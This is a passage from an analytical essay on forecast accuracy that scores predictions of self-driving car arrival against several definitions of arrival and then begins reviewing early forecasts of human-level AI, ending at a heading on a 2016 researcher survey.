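Wagenvoort's simulations show what happens when a technology is at 5 per cent of its ceiling, but a forecaster cannot observe that percentage for a new technology. Nuclear power in 1974 and solar power in 2010 were both growing rapidly, and only later data showed how much further each could grow. Raising every fitted ceiling would have improved the solar forecast but made the nuclear one worse.

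## When self-driving cars arrived, by each definition of arrival

People have used "self-driving car" for everything from an empty prototype on a quiet street to a family car that can drive anywhere by itself. Some of these arrived more than ten years apart, and others have not arrived at all. Suppose someone forecast in 2010 that self-driving cars would arrive in 2020. That forecast was five years too late if arrival means the first passenger trip on public roads without a human driver, which took place in 2015, but six years too early if it means driverless taxis reaching a tenth American city, which happened in 2026. Scoring real forecasts therefore requires dates for the possible meanings of "arrival".

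### The levels of automation

SAE International, which sets standards for vehicle engineers, divides driving automation into six levels. At level 0 a human does all the driving, perhaps with help from warnings or emergency braking. A level 1 system either steers or controls the speed. A level 2 system does both, but the driver must always watch the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person behind the wheel must take over when prompted. At level 4 nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, but the car drives itself only within set limits, such as a mapped area in good weather. Level 5 has no such limits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that no company was claiming to have reached level 5.

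The levels describe what a system can do, not how many people can use it. A single level 4 prototype and a level 4 taxi fleet in ten cities have the same rating, so "level 4 by 2020" could be a forecast of either capability or deployment.

### The events and their dates

The table lists eight events that a forecaster could have meant. Remote staff may assist the cars in any of the driverless services.

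| Event | Status in December 2026 | Date and place |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle completes a long desert course by itself | Reached | October 2005, Mojave Desert |
| Vehicles drive themselves through traffic in a mock town | Reached | November 2007, California |
| A passenger travels on public roads without a human driver | Reached | October 2015, Google in Austin |
| A driverless service opens to the public | Reached | October 2020, Waymo near Phoenix |
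| A driverless service charges fares in a large city | Reached | June 2022, Cruise in San Francisco |
| The public can take driverless trips on motorways | Reached, now suspended | November 2025, Waymo in California |
| Driverless services operate in ten US cities | Reached | February 2026 by invitation, October 2026 for anyone |
| A car on sale needs no driver anywhere | Not reached | None |

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised the first two events, which were races. No vehicle finished its first desert race, in March 2004, and the best one covered just over seven of the course's roughly 140 miles. Five vehicles finished the next race, in 2005. In 2007 the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars on a disused air base, but with no pedestrians. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype with no steering wheel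 or pedals. Google's project later became Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet.

The date of the first paid service in a large city depends on what counts as one. Waymo's 2020 service already charged fares, but it covered only some of Phoenix's suburbs. In June 2022 California allowed General Motors' Cruise to charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco. Waymo began charging there in August 2023 and dropped its waiting list in June 2024. EVMagz, a news site about electric vehicles, dates Waymo's San Francisco launch to 2024. A scorer could therefore choose 2020, 2022, 2023 or 2024.

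The date of the ten-city milestone also depends on whether invitation-only service counts. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced in February that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando had brought the total to ten metropolitan areas, but only people with an invitation could ride in those four. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone in Dallas could book a ride from 4 August. Waymo announced the same for Houston later that month and added San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October. With Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, that made ten cities open to anyone, though customers in Austin and Atlanta book through Uber and may get a human driver.

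The last event in the table is closest to what many people first imagined. Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" originally suggested a private vehicle that would take a family wherever it asked, but now usually means a taxi service. A few carmakers have sold cars with level 3 systems for certain motorways, but the cars' owners still have to be ready to drive.

Another possible milestone is a car that drives more safely than people do. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). If the comparison is fair, Waymo has reached that milestone within its service areas. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the safety record of older versions may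 not apply to the current one. A good average can also hide particular weaknesses, such as the repeated trouble Waymo's cars have had with roadworks.

### Services that stopped

Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city, according to Brooks. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service late that year and shut Cruise down in December 2024.

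Waymo has twice withdrawn from freeways. The first pause began on 19 May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software. At the end of July it began returning to freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

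The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from running driverless cars on freeways, calling this an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too. It had been offering freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its taxis still run on ordinary streets, and it still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

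Neither reversal changes when something first happened. A forecast that the public could take driverless freeway trips by 2025 came true in November 2025, even though those trips have since stopped. A forecast that such trips would be routine by 2026 is harder to defend, because the service has been suspended for more than two months in total.

### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo, by far the largest operator in the United States, provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used data from a state regulator to calculate that about 357,000 of Waymo's weekly rides in September were in California. That was 50 per cent more than a year earlier but only about 8 per cent above the previous weekly peak, in April.

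Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. Estimates that Brooks collected for August 2025 add up to 1,836, so the fleet has probably more than doubled in 14 months. It still amounts to fewer than two in every 100,000 of the roughly 260 million cars in the United States. Any forecast that most cars, or even one in a hundred, would be driverless by now was far too early.

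Waymo counted 14 cities in September, when service opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gives 15 for November. A milestone based on the number of cities gives each one equal weight, although their fleets differ greatly in size. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio.

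Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco in vehicles without a steering wheel. At the start of 2026 its rides were free, and passengers had to apply to the company first. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Zoox's San Francisco service area had grown but was much smaller than Waymo's, and that the service was still not really available to the public.

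Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat to intervene if necessary, so those rides were not driverless. According to Brooks, every Tesla taxi in mid-2026 had a human driver either inside or following in another car. A taxi followed by another car is literally driverless, but a company can't expand far if every taxi needs a second car and driver. *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (Associated Press, February 2026) described both Tesla and Zoox as still testing in a few cities.

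China also has large driverless services. Baidu's Apollo Go, whose biggest market is Wuhan, reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. That figure is over a year old, too old for a comparison with Waymo today. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis. A forecast about "the world" or "a major city" should therefore not be scored on American evidence alone.

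### Whether cars with remote help count

Every large American driverless service has relied on people outside the car. Brooks describes three groups at Waymo. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look at images from a car's cameras and give it instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers go to the car for around $20, for example to close a door a passenger left open.

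Brooks argues that this is not what companies promised, because they said the cars would drive themselves. "It is not autonomous driving," Reimer told *Fortune*, calling it highly automated with many human components behind the scenes. Waymo, however, describes its rides as "fully autonomous".

Under SAE's standard, a car can receive remote assistance and still be at level 4, provided that it does all the driving and can bring itself to a safe stop without human help. In remote assistance, a distant person gives the car information or advice so that it can continue its trip. The standard distinguishes this from remote driving, in which the distant person operates the car. It therefore does not support Brooks's further belief that remote help falls short of level 4.

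Remote assistance was also not a late addition to the industry's plans. In 2021, the transport engineer Steven Shladover wrote in Scientific American's *'Self-Driving' Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* that virtually every developer of cars without a driver on board expected to rely on it. But he thought the subject had received too little public attention. Someone who heard a company promise a self-driving taxi in 2017 could reasonably have expected one that needed no human help.

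Part of the disagreement is about how often the cars need help. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that it was "believed to be every few miles". Hubbard's data for California show a much lower rate. From July to September, Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped them, over 33.3 million miles, or about one stop every 200 miles. The data cover only stops, so they may leave out advice that staff gave while a car kept moving, which could explain some of the difference.

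The cars made about four such stops for every hundred rides, but they drove nearly half of their miles with no rider aboard. If the stops were spread evenly over all miles, about two in every hundred passenger trips included one. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the data do not show that the cars needed help less often.

Remote help is needed so rarely that its cost should not cancel out the savings from removing the driver, as Brooks thinks it might. Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in California, by Bloomberg's estimates, and they made about 1,760 of these stops a day, fewer than one per car. Even if every stop took a remote worker ten minutes, a day's stops would fill about 37 eight-hour shifts, compared with at least 2,100 shifts if each car had a human driver. This comparison leaves out other support staff and assumes that requests arrive evenly through the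 day.

Waymo's self-driving cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended its service in the area. To avoid this, a company needs either enough staff for the worst day or cars that request confirmation less often. Waymo chose to update its software so that the cars could act more decisively in a power cut.

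Needing help at the same rate would be a bigger obstacle for a private car. A car driven 10,000 miles a year would stop for assistance about 49 times, or nearly once a week, so its owner would need a permanent connection to a staffed control centre.

How a forecast scores depends more on its wording than on the label "self-driving". A forecast of taxis with no driver on board came true in 2020, unless the forecaster clearly meant cars that never need human help, which have not arrived. For one of his own predictions, about taxi services in fifty cities, Brooks now accepts remote help but not a safety driver in the front seats.

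## Forecasts of self-driving cars, scored

Companies usually expected self-driving cars too early, often by many years, and the dates experts gave in surveys kept getting later. A few forecasts look too late, but only if today's driverless taxis count as the arrival of self-driving cars.

Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, collected forecasts for the United States or the whole world up to September 2022. They read 633 articles and reports in full and found dates in 100 of them, most of which repeated someone else's dates. Tracing the dates to their origins left 67 timelines from 43 sources. They also collected 36 company predictions from press releases and news articles, but this search was not exhaustive, so that sample may be biased.

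In the research literature, the median forecast put commercial availability six years away. Where a source gave a range, this figure uses the earlier year. The median was five years for level 4 cars, which drive themselves within set limits, and 13 years for level 5 cars, which have no such limits. Companies were more optimistic, with a median of 4.5 years for private cars and 3.5 for taxi and delivery services. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that companies had money at stake, while outside researchers lacked current information about the technology and relied on the history of other inventions.

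### The company forecasts

By September 2022, according to Agrawal and colleagues, 23 of the 36 company predictions had failed. They also concluded that no group's timeline for mass deployment had been met, but many of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. Of the 27 forecasts of commercial availability in the research literature, 14 gave a first date after 2022.

A few of the 23 failures are debatable. In 2015 Ford's chief executive predicted that self-driving cars would be available in limited areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford. Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020, so the forecast was right if a taxi service counts. Honda planned to mass-produce a level 3 car, whose driver must take over when prompted, by 2020. According to Gizmodo, it introduced one in March 2021, about three months late, although a single model may not count as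 mass production. Two other forecasts, from BMW and Ford, were for 2022 and still had three months left when they were scored.

Most of the others were clearly too early. Tesla expected to sell driverless cars by 2018, but private cars still need an owner who is ready to drive, so that forecast was more than eight years too early. In 2017 General Motors planned a commercial fleet "at scale" for 2019, according to the Center for Automotive Research. Its subsidiary Cruise did not charge for driverless rides until June 2022, and then only at night in part of San Francisco. Gizmodo lists some predictions that are not in the review. In 2016 Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years, and Business Insider forecast ten million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, though it did not expect all of them to be fully autonomous.

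Some of these statements may have been ambitions rather than forecasts. In 2014 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, talked about his young son never needing a driving licence. Agrawal and colleagues treat this as a prediction that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2019, while the Center for Automotive Research describes it as Urmson's goal. A team can set a goal it expects to miss, so scoring every goal as a forecast exaggerates how optimistic people were.

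Nine more company predictions fell due by the end of 2025. The table scores them against the later record.

| Company | Made | Due | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renault-Nissan | 2017 | 2020 | Self-driving taxis with safety drivers in cities | Already existed in 2016 |
| Intel | 2012 | 2022 | Driverless private cars on sale | Too early by more than four years |
| Motional | 2020 | 2023 | Automated taxis with Lyft in major US cities | Too early |
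| Pony.ai | 2021 | 2023 | "Automotive-grade" production of a fleet | Too vague to score |
| Aurora | 2019 | 2024 | Self-driving taxis on the road | Right, but too early if it meant thousands |
| Continental | 2016 | 2025 | Automated cars for motorways | Four years too late if level 3 counts |
| Nissan | 2016 | 2025 | Driverless private cars on sale | Too early by more than a year |
| Honda | 2017 | 2025 | "Production-ready" level 4 private car | Too early by more than a year |
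| Renault-Nissan | 2017 | 2025 | Driverless taxis available | Five years too late if any company's taxis count |

The first prediction can't be scored for timing, because Uber had offered free rides with safety drivers in Pittsburgh since 2016. Motional's plan was only partly fulfilled. Lyft customers in Las Vegas could hail a self-driving car in 2022, but it carried two safety drivers, and Las Vegas is only one city. Aurora's forecast came from Urmson, by then its chief executive. Agrawal and colleagues report that he expected "potentially thousands" of vehicles by 2024, but the headline of the article they cite says hundreds. The headline's figure was right, and Waymo's driverless fleet was still a little under two thousand in August 2025.

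The two forecasts that could count as too late do so only if read generously. Continental's was too late if it meant cars like Honda's, which drive themselves only in certain conditions, but too early if it meant cars that could handle any motorway journey without a driver standing by. Renault-Nissan's second forecast was too late if Waymo's 2020 launch counts as fulfilling it, but too early if the companies meant their own taxis.

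Four of the 36 predictions are for dates still in the future. Hyundai and General Motors predicted self-driving private cars for 2030, and Uber predicted a driverless fleet for the same year. The fourth, for 2042, is attributed to Zoox and is probably a misunderstanding, as explained below.

### Musk's dates and the problem of repeated forecasts

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, is responsible for much of the industry's reputation for optimism. In January 2016 he predicted that by 2018 a Tesla could drive itself from New York to Los Angeles, and later that year Tesla aimed to demonstrate a coast-to-coast trip in 2017. In 2017 Musk said that level 5 was two years away. In 2019 the company expected "feature-complete" self-driving by the end of the year and driverless taxis run by Tesla owners in 2020, though the Center for Automotive Research gives 2021 for the taxis. In 2021 the technology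 was supposed to be ready by December. As of mid-2026, every Tesla taxi still had a human driver in the car or in another car behind it.

These predictions looked ahead two years or less, and each missed by more than five years, with the largest miss exceeding nine. They support the claim that short-run forecasts are too early, but they are a poor guide to how common the problem is. Tesla accounts for six of the 36 company predictions and more than a quarter of the 23 failures. All six concern much the same technology, so they should count as little more than one observation.

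Counting forecasts also gives too much weight to technologies that are late. Suppose the developers of two inventions each announce every year that theirs will be ready the next year. The first invention takes one year, and the second takes ten. The first team has made one correct forecast, while the second has made nine that were too early and one that was correct. Nine of the 11 forecasts were too early, even though one of the two inventions was on time. A collection of forecasts about self-driving cars has the same problem, because people would have stopped making forecasts if the cars had arrived in 2018.

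### Fleet shares for 2030 and 2050

Agrawal and colleagues found 26 forecasts of market share, 11 of which gave a percentage of all vehicles. Those forecasts typically put automated vehicles at 10 to 25 per cent of the fleet by 2030 and more than half by 2050. One, from a 2018 study, gave a range starting at 10 per cent in 2022, which proved far too high, and the others are not yet due.

The forecasts for 2030 will almost certainly prove too early. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, while the United States had about 260 million cars in total. For driverless cars to make up 10 per cent of that total by the end of 2030, their number would have to double about every four months. Waymo's fleet has recently taken up to 14 months to double.

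Today's tiny share is a much weaker guide to 2050. Reaching half of all cars by then would take 15 doublings in 24 years, or one about every 19 months. A company can grow that fast from a small base, but sustaining the rate until it has replaced more than a hundred million vehicles would be far harder. These forecasts could still prove too early or too late. Many of them were also poorly supported. TRB's *Realistic Timing Estimates for Automated Vehicle Implementation*, the introduction to a US research programme's report on such forecasts, notes that most studies of the effects of automated vehicles simply assume that they will become the dominant form of transport.

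### Automated highways, 1967 to 1997

In 1939, General Motors showed visitors a model of highways full of self-driving cars. From the 1960s to the 1990s, engineers expected such cars to rely heavily on equipment in the road. In an *automated highway system*, equipment in the road and the cars would control traffic and let vehicles travel safely half a second to two seconds apart. Agrawal and colleagues found six forecasts of these systems.

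Four of the forecasts concerned when the technology would be ready. A 1967 article in *Popular Science* gave 1970 to 1985, and a 1981 study gave 1990 to 2000. Reports from 1996 and 1997 predicted it would be ready by 2000 and 2005. The other two forecasts concerned commercial availability. One from 1976 gave 2000 to 2020, and one from 1991 gave 2026.

No automated highway system ever opened to the public, and in 1997 the US Department of Transportation turned its attention to intelligent vehicles. Taken literally, the forecasts of availability were too early or may never come true. But drivers wanted a car that could take them along a motorway, and cared little whether the road or the car did the steering, so the forecasts can also be scored by when such a car became available. Waymo began offering the public driverless motorway trips in November 2025. By that standard, the 1991 forecast,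 made 34 years earlier, was only a year too late, and the 1976 forecast was at least five years too early.

The forecasts of technical readiness are harder to judge. Brooks recounts that in 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. If this counts as automated highway driving, the 1967 forecast was slightly too early and the 1981 forecast was too late. If the test is a working system of closely spaced cars on a public road, both were too early. Choosing a demonstration or a usable system as the test can therefore change whether a forecast counts as too early or too late, even when the forecast and the event are decades apart.

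### How expert surveys slipped

Experts surveyed by the consulting firm McKinsey also moved their dates back repeatedly. McKinsey's *What is a self-driving car?* describes a survey in which expected adoption had slipped by two or three years at every level of automation. Experts now expected level 4 taxis to be commercially available at scale by 2030 and fully autonomous trucking to become viable between 2028 and 2031. Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly* reports that most dates slipped by another one to two years between the 2023 survey and the next. McKinsey's *Where to next?* acknowledges that timelines for market maturity have been "continuously delayed", and the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also says that deployment forecasts have tended to be too optimistic.

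When experts push a forecast date back, they now consider their earlier date too early, but they could have overreacted to a setback. Self-driving taxis could still operate "at scale by 2030", depending on what counts as scale. But a well-calibrated group should revise its dates in both directions as news comes in, and both of these revisions moved the dates later.

McKinsey did better with a more modest forecast. According to Gizmodo, it wrote in 2017 that level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, at first only in particular areas, and that proving them reliable might take years. Waymo opened its public service three years later, in a limited area. Many companies were promising far more at the time of McKinsey's forecast, so excitement did not lead everyone to choose dates that were too early.

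### Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions that many readers considered very pessimistic. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction can err only by being too late, since it remains correct even if the event takes another century. This makes it easy for a sceptic to build a good record, as Bryan Caplan did by betting against bold claims.

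Brooks expected the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with marked stops and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2022. (His recent posts give 2021.) Cruise's night-time service in San Francisco fits the date well. Waymo's 2020 service was earlier, but it covered only suburbs of Phoenix. Brooks expected service in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and it happened in 2026. In mid-2026 he also declared that he had been right to predict fewer than fifty cities before 2028. That seems safe, because Waymo had reached only 15 by November.

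The prediction most likely to be wrong is that no driverless taxi in a major city would let passengers choose arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Brooks meant service like that of Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis, as opposed to early driverless services, which he expected to use marked stops like those for buses. Passengers now choose a point in an app instead. The prediction was ten years too late if Cruise's 2022 service counts, or 12 years too late if Waymo's 2020 service does.

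Brooks still treats the 2032 prediction as open. One defence is that the cars sometimes need remote help, but he accepts such help when scoring the prediction about fifty cities. By the same rule, he would probably have to mark the 2032 prediction as too late, unless the points don't count as arbitrary when the cars stop a short walk from the requested place.

Brooks could also defend the 2032 date by citing his original post, which said that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" and that the true test was whether owners of driverless taxis made money. If none of today's services passes that test, they don't prove the 2032 date wrong. But then the first taxi service and ten-city milestones haven't been met either, and Brooks can't claim those dates as accurate.

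Although Brooks may have been too pessimistic about what self-driving cars could do, he may also have been too optimistic about how quickly cities would change for them. He predicted that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a substantial area by 2031. In mid-2026 he said that this prediction was "in grave danger", because no city except perhaps Singapore had even considered such a ban.

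### Zoox's remark and other late forecasts

Amazon's Zoox has the longest horizon among the company predictions. Agrawal and colleagues record a 2022 statement that the technology needed for automated vehicles was 20 to 30 years away, but they do not name its source. If Zoox did say this, it would be an extreme case of gloom after disappointment, because the company was about to test a driverless taxi on public roads.

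The statement probably comes from an interview with Zoox's chief executive, Bloomberg's *Zoox CEO Aicha Evans (EXTENDED VERSION)* (2022). Asked when people would be able to ride in a Zoox, Evans said that in Las Vegas it would be "much sooner than you think". She guessed that her grandchildren would not need driving licences, and said it would take "a few decades at scale when anybody can be in one". If this is the source, Evans was predicting when the vehicles would be everywhere, not when the technology would work.

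Other statements from the company that year support this interpretation. Forbes' *Part 3 In A Conversation With Zoox’s Jesse Levinson* reports that Levinson, Zoox's technology chief, hoped most of the world's major urban areas would have adopted robotaxis by 2032. Cantrill and Lacqua report that Evans told a conference in September 2022 that autonomous vehicles would be in cities "sooner than people expect", but would not give a date for Zoox. The 2042 forecast should therefore not count as evidence that companies became too pessimistic.

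Zoox had earlier been too optimistic. At a Stanford event in May 2017, published as STVP's *Self-Driving Cars for Everyone* (2024), its founders said they aimed to be ready to expand a driverless city service in 2020. Gerut (2025) reported in *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* that the company was still giving its rides away at the end of 2025 and hoped to charge for them in Las Vegas early the next year.

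Beiker's *Deployment of Automated Driving*, from around 2016, is a better candidate for a late forecast. Based on expert interviews and media reports, it predicted automated shuttles before the end of the decade but automated motorway driving and delivery services only some 20 years later. The motorway date was about ten years too late if Waymo's motorway trips in 2025 count, but the forecast is still open if the experts meant routine use by ordinary drivers on any motorway.

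### Errors by source, horizon and definition

The next table covers every forecast in the review of when level 4 or driverless taxis would be available, except company forecasts that allowed a safety driver. It also includes Brooks's 2032 prediction. Each column measures the signed timing error against a different event: the first driverless service open to the public, in 2020; the first to charge fares in a large city, in 2022; and driverless services open to anyone in ten US cities, in 2026. Positive numbers mean the forecast was too early. The scoring is generous to company forecasts because any company's taxis count, including a competitor's.

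| Made | Source | Horizon (years) | First service | Large city | Ten cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Research (two forecasts) | 6 | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| 2015 | Uber | 15 | −10 | −8 | −4 |
| 2017 | Ford | 4 | −1 | +1 | +5 |
| 2017 | Renault-Nissan | 8 | −5 | −3 | +1 |
| 2018 | Research (midpoint of a range) | 1.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +6.5 |
| 2018 | Research | 2 | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| 2018 | Research | 4 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
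| 2018 | Brooks | 14 | −12 | −10 | −6 |
| 2019 | Tesla | 1 | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| 2020 | Research | 0 | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| 2020 | Research | 4 | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| 2020 | Research | 5 | −5 | −3 | +1 |
| 2022 | Research | 8 | Already open | Already open | −4 |

The accuracy of most of these forecasts depends on what counts as the arrival of self-driving cars. None was more than half a year too early for the first public service, while all but three were too early for the ten-city milestone. Research forecasts look excellent in the first column, but they may have referred to something larger than a service in a few suburbs of Phoenix.

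There is less room for disagreement about private cars. Five research forecasts gave dates of 2025 or earlier for when people would be able to buy level 4 or level 5 cars, and two of them gave 2020. All five were too early, as were the forecasts from Intel, Nissan and Tesla. Their exact errors are unknown because cars that don't need a driver ready to take over are still not on general sale.

In the ten-city column, every forecast with a horizon of six years or less was too early, and three of the four longer ones were too late. This pattern fits the horizon reading of Amara's law, but it is bound to appear when all the forecasts concern the same event. The signed error is the year of the event minus the year the forecast was made, minus the horizon. Among forecasts made in the same year, each extra year of horizon therefore reduces the signed error by one year, so lengthening the horizon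 eventually turns a forecast that is too early into one that is too late.

This is an extreme version of the noise described earlier. Some inventions take longer than others, so when forecasts cover many inventions, a long horizon can reflect a longer actual wait. But when people forecast the same event in the same year, the actual wait is the same for all of them, and their forecasts differ only because of error. The variance of the waits in the earlier formula is then zero, so the individual forecast gets no weight. Forecasts of a single event can't contradict the horizon reading as long as some people name dates before the event and others name dates after it.

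The average error is more informative because it shows that companies and researchers underestimated how long it would take for self-driving taxis to spread to ten cities and for private cars to drive themselves. It is not evidence that long horizons make forecasters pessimistic.

### After the disappointment of 2019

By 2019 many launch dates had passed, and expectations fell. Under the disappointment reading, forecasts made after this should be too late. The research forecasts in the table did move in that direction. Against the ten-city milestone, their median error was six years too early for those made in 2014–2018 and about a year and a half too early for those made in 2020–2022.

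Part of that change is automatic, because a later forecast can't name a year that has already passed, so it helps to compare each forecast with the time that actually remained. In 2018 the ten-city milestone was eight years away, and researchers predicted it would take one and a half to four years. In 2020 it was six years away, and they predicted zero, four and five years. The 2020 forecasts were closer but still too optimistic. Only the 2022 forecast was too late. It predicted eight years when four remained, and it may have been about a different kind of service.

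Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) made one of the forecasts in that group, a cautious one that followed the disappointment. They expected fully automated driving to remain limited to certain regions and climates for at least ten years, and the wider change in transport to take longer. More than six years later, driverless cars still operate only within limited areas. The forecast is on course to be right, but it can't be fully scored until the end of 2030.

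Companies did not become too pessimistic either. Seven of the 36 company predictions date from 2020 to 2022, and four of those were for no more than two years ahead. The target dates of five of the seven have passed, and none of those dates was clearly too late. Tesla's prediction of level 5 by the end of 2021 was as wrong as its earlier ones.

However, the companies that became pessimistic may have stopped making forecasts. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving divisions in 2020 and 2021, and Ford dropped its plans in 2022. These companies presumably thought that a profitable service was too far away, but selling a division doesn't produce a dated forecast. The remaining forecasts come disproportionately from companies that were still hopeful, so they could hide a real shift towards pessimism.

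A swing in public mood is easier to find. In January 2024, after authorities had ordered Cruise's taxis off the streets, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that sceptics might feel "ultimately validated". Waymo has since expanded to 15 cities. Anyone who concluded in 2024 that driverless taxis had failed was wrong, but such a vague belief gives no date, so its timing can't be scored. Gizmodo cites a 2020 Business Insider story suggesting that total autonomy could be "decades" away, which is closer to a dated forecast. If "total autonomy" meant cars that can go anywhere, nobody can yet say that the forecast was too late.

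Self-driving cars therefore provide good evidence that forecasts made during a period of excitement can be much too early, but little evidence that later forecasts were too late. Several dozen forecasts about self-driving cars should count as little more than one case in an estimate of how often new technologies arrive later than expected, because the same technical problems, regulators and investors affected nearly all of the forecasts, and many of the forecasters had read each other's work.

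## Forecasts of AI milestones and of human-level AI

The founders of AI research expected machines to match people far too soon. Forecasts made since 2016 of AI's abilities have erred in both directions, and the largest known errors were mathematics forecasts that were decades too late. Human-level AI has not arrived, so forecasts of it have either already proved too early or cannot be judged yet.

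### Simon's predictions and the first decades

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of those founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) dates the chess milestone to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, which makes that forecast 30 years too early. Dates for the other three depend on what counts as an important theorem, valuable music or a theory in program form. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

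Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. AGIRecord, a website that collects such forecasts, cites a 1965 book for the line, which would put the deadline in 1985 and make the forecast at least 41 years too early. Muehlhauser (2016) traced the sentence to 1960 and found that Simon still expected people to keep many jobs, especially those involving rough surroundings or face-to-face service, because machines would have a smaller advantage there. This makes his forecast about employment less extreme but doesn't change his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

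Other early forecasts were less extreme than their reputation. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. The 50 years ended in 2022, so more than half of the respondents were too early, but a large minority were not.

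Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said it would take "five to 500 years". On the disappointment reading of Amara's law, forecasts from this period should have been too late, but McCarthy's range is so wide that it can hardly be wrong, and most researchers gave no date.

### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

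*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to test two popular theories. One, called the Maes–Garreau law, holds that people predict AI will arrive just before they would die, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the theory were right, older people would also predict much shorter waits, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

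The other theory, that AI is always about twenty years away, fit the predictions better: 34 of the 95 put AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that people choose this range because it makes their work sound relevant without exposing them to failure during their careers. Repeating the same estimate every year is a mistake if the field is making progress, but it can be reasonable otherwise. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year should put its median arrival 20 years away, and should give the same estimate the next year if AI hasn't arrived.

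Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. When people were correctly classified, 54 per cent of researchers working on general AI predicted that it was 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers. This resembles the optimism that Tichy found among people closest to an innovation, although people who expect general AI soon may also be more likely to choose to work on it.

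Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, all because they were too early. Until human-level AI exists, such predictions can fail only in this way, so the failures don't show whether the predictions still open are too early or too late.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

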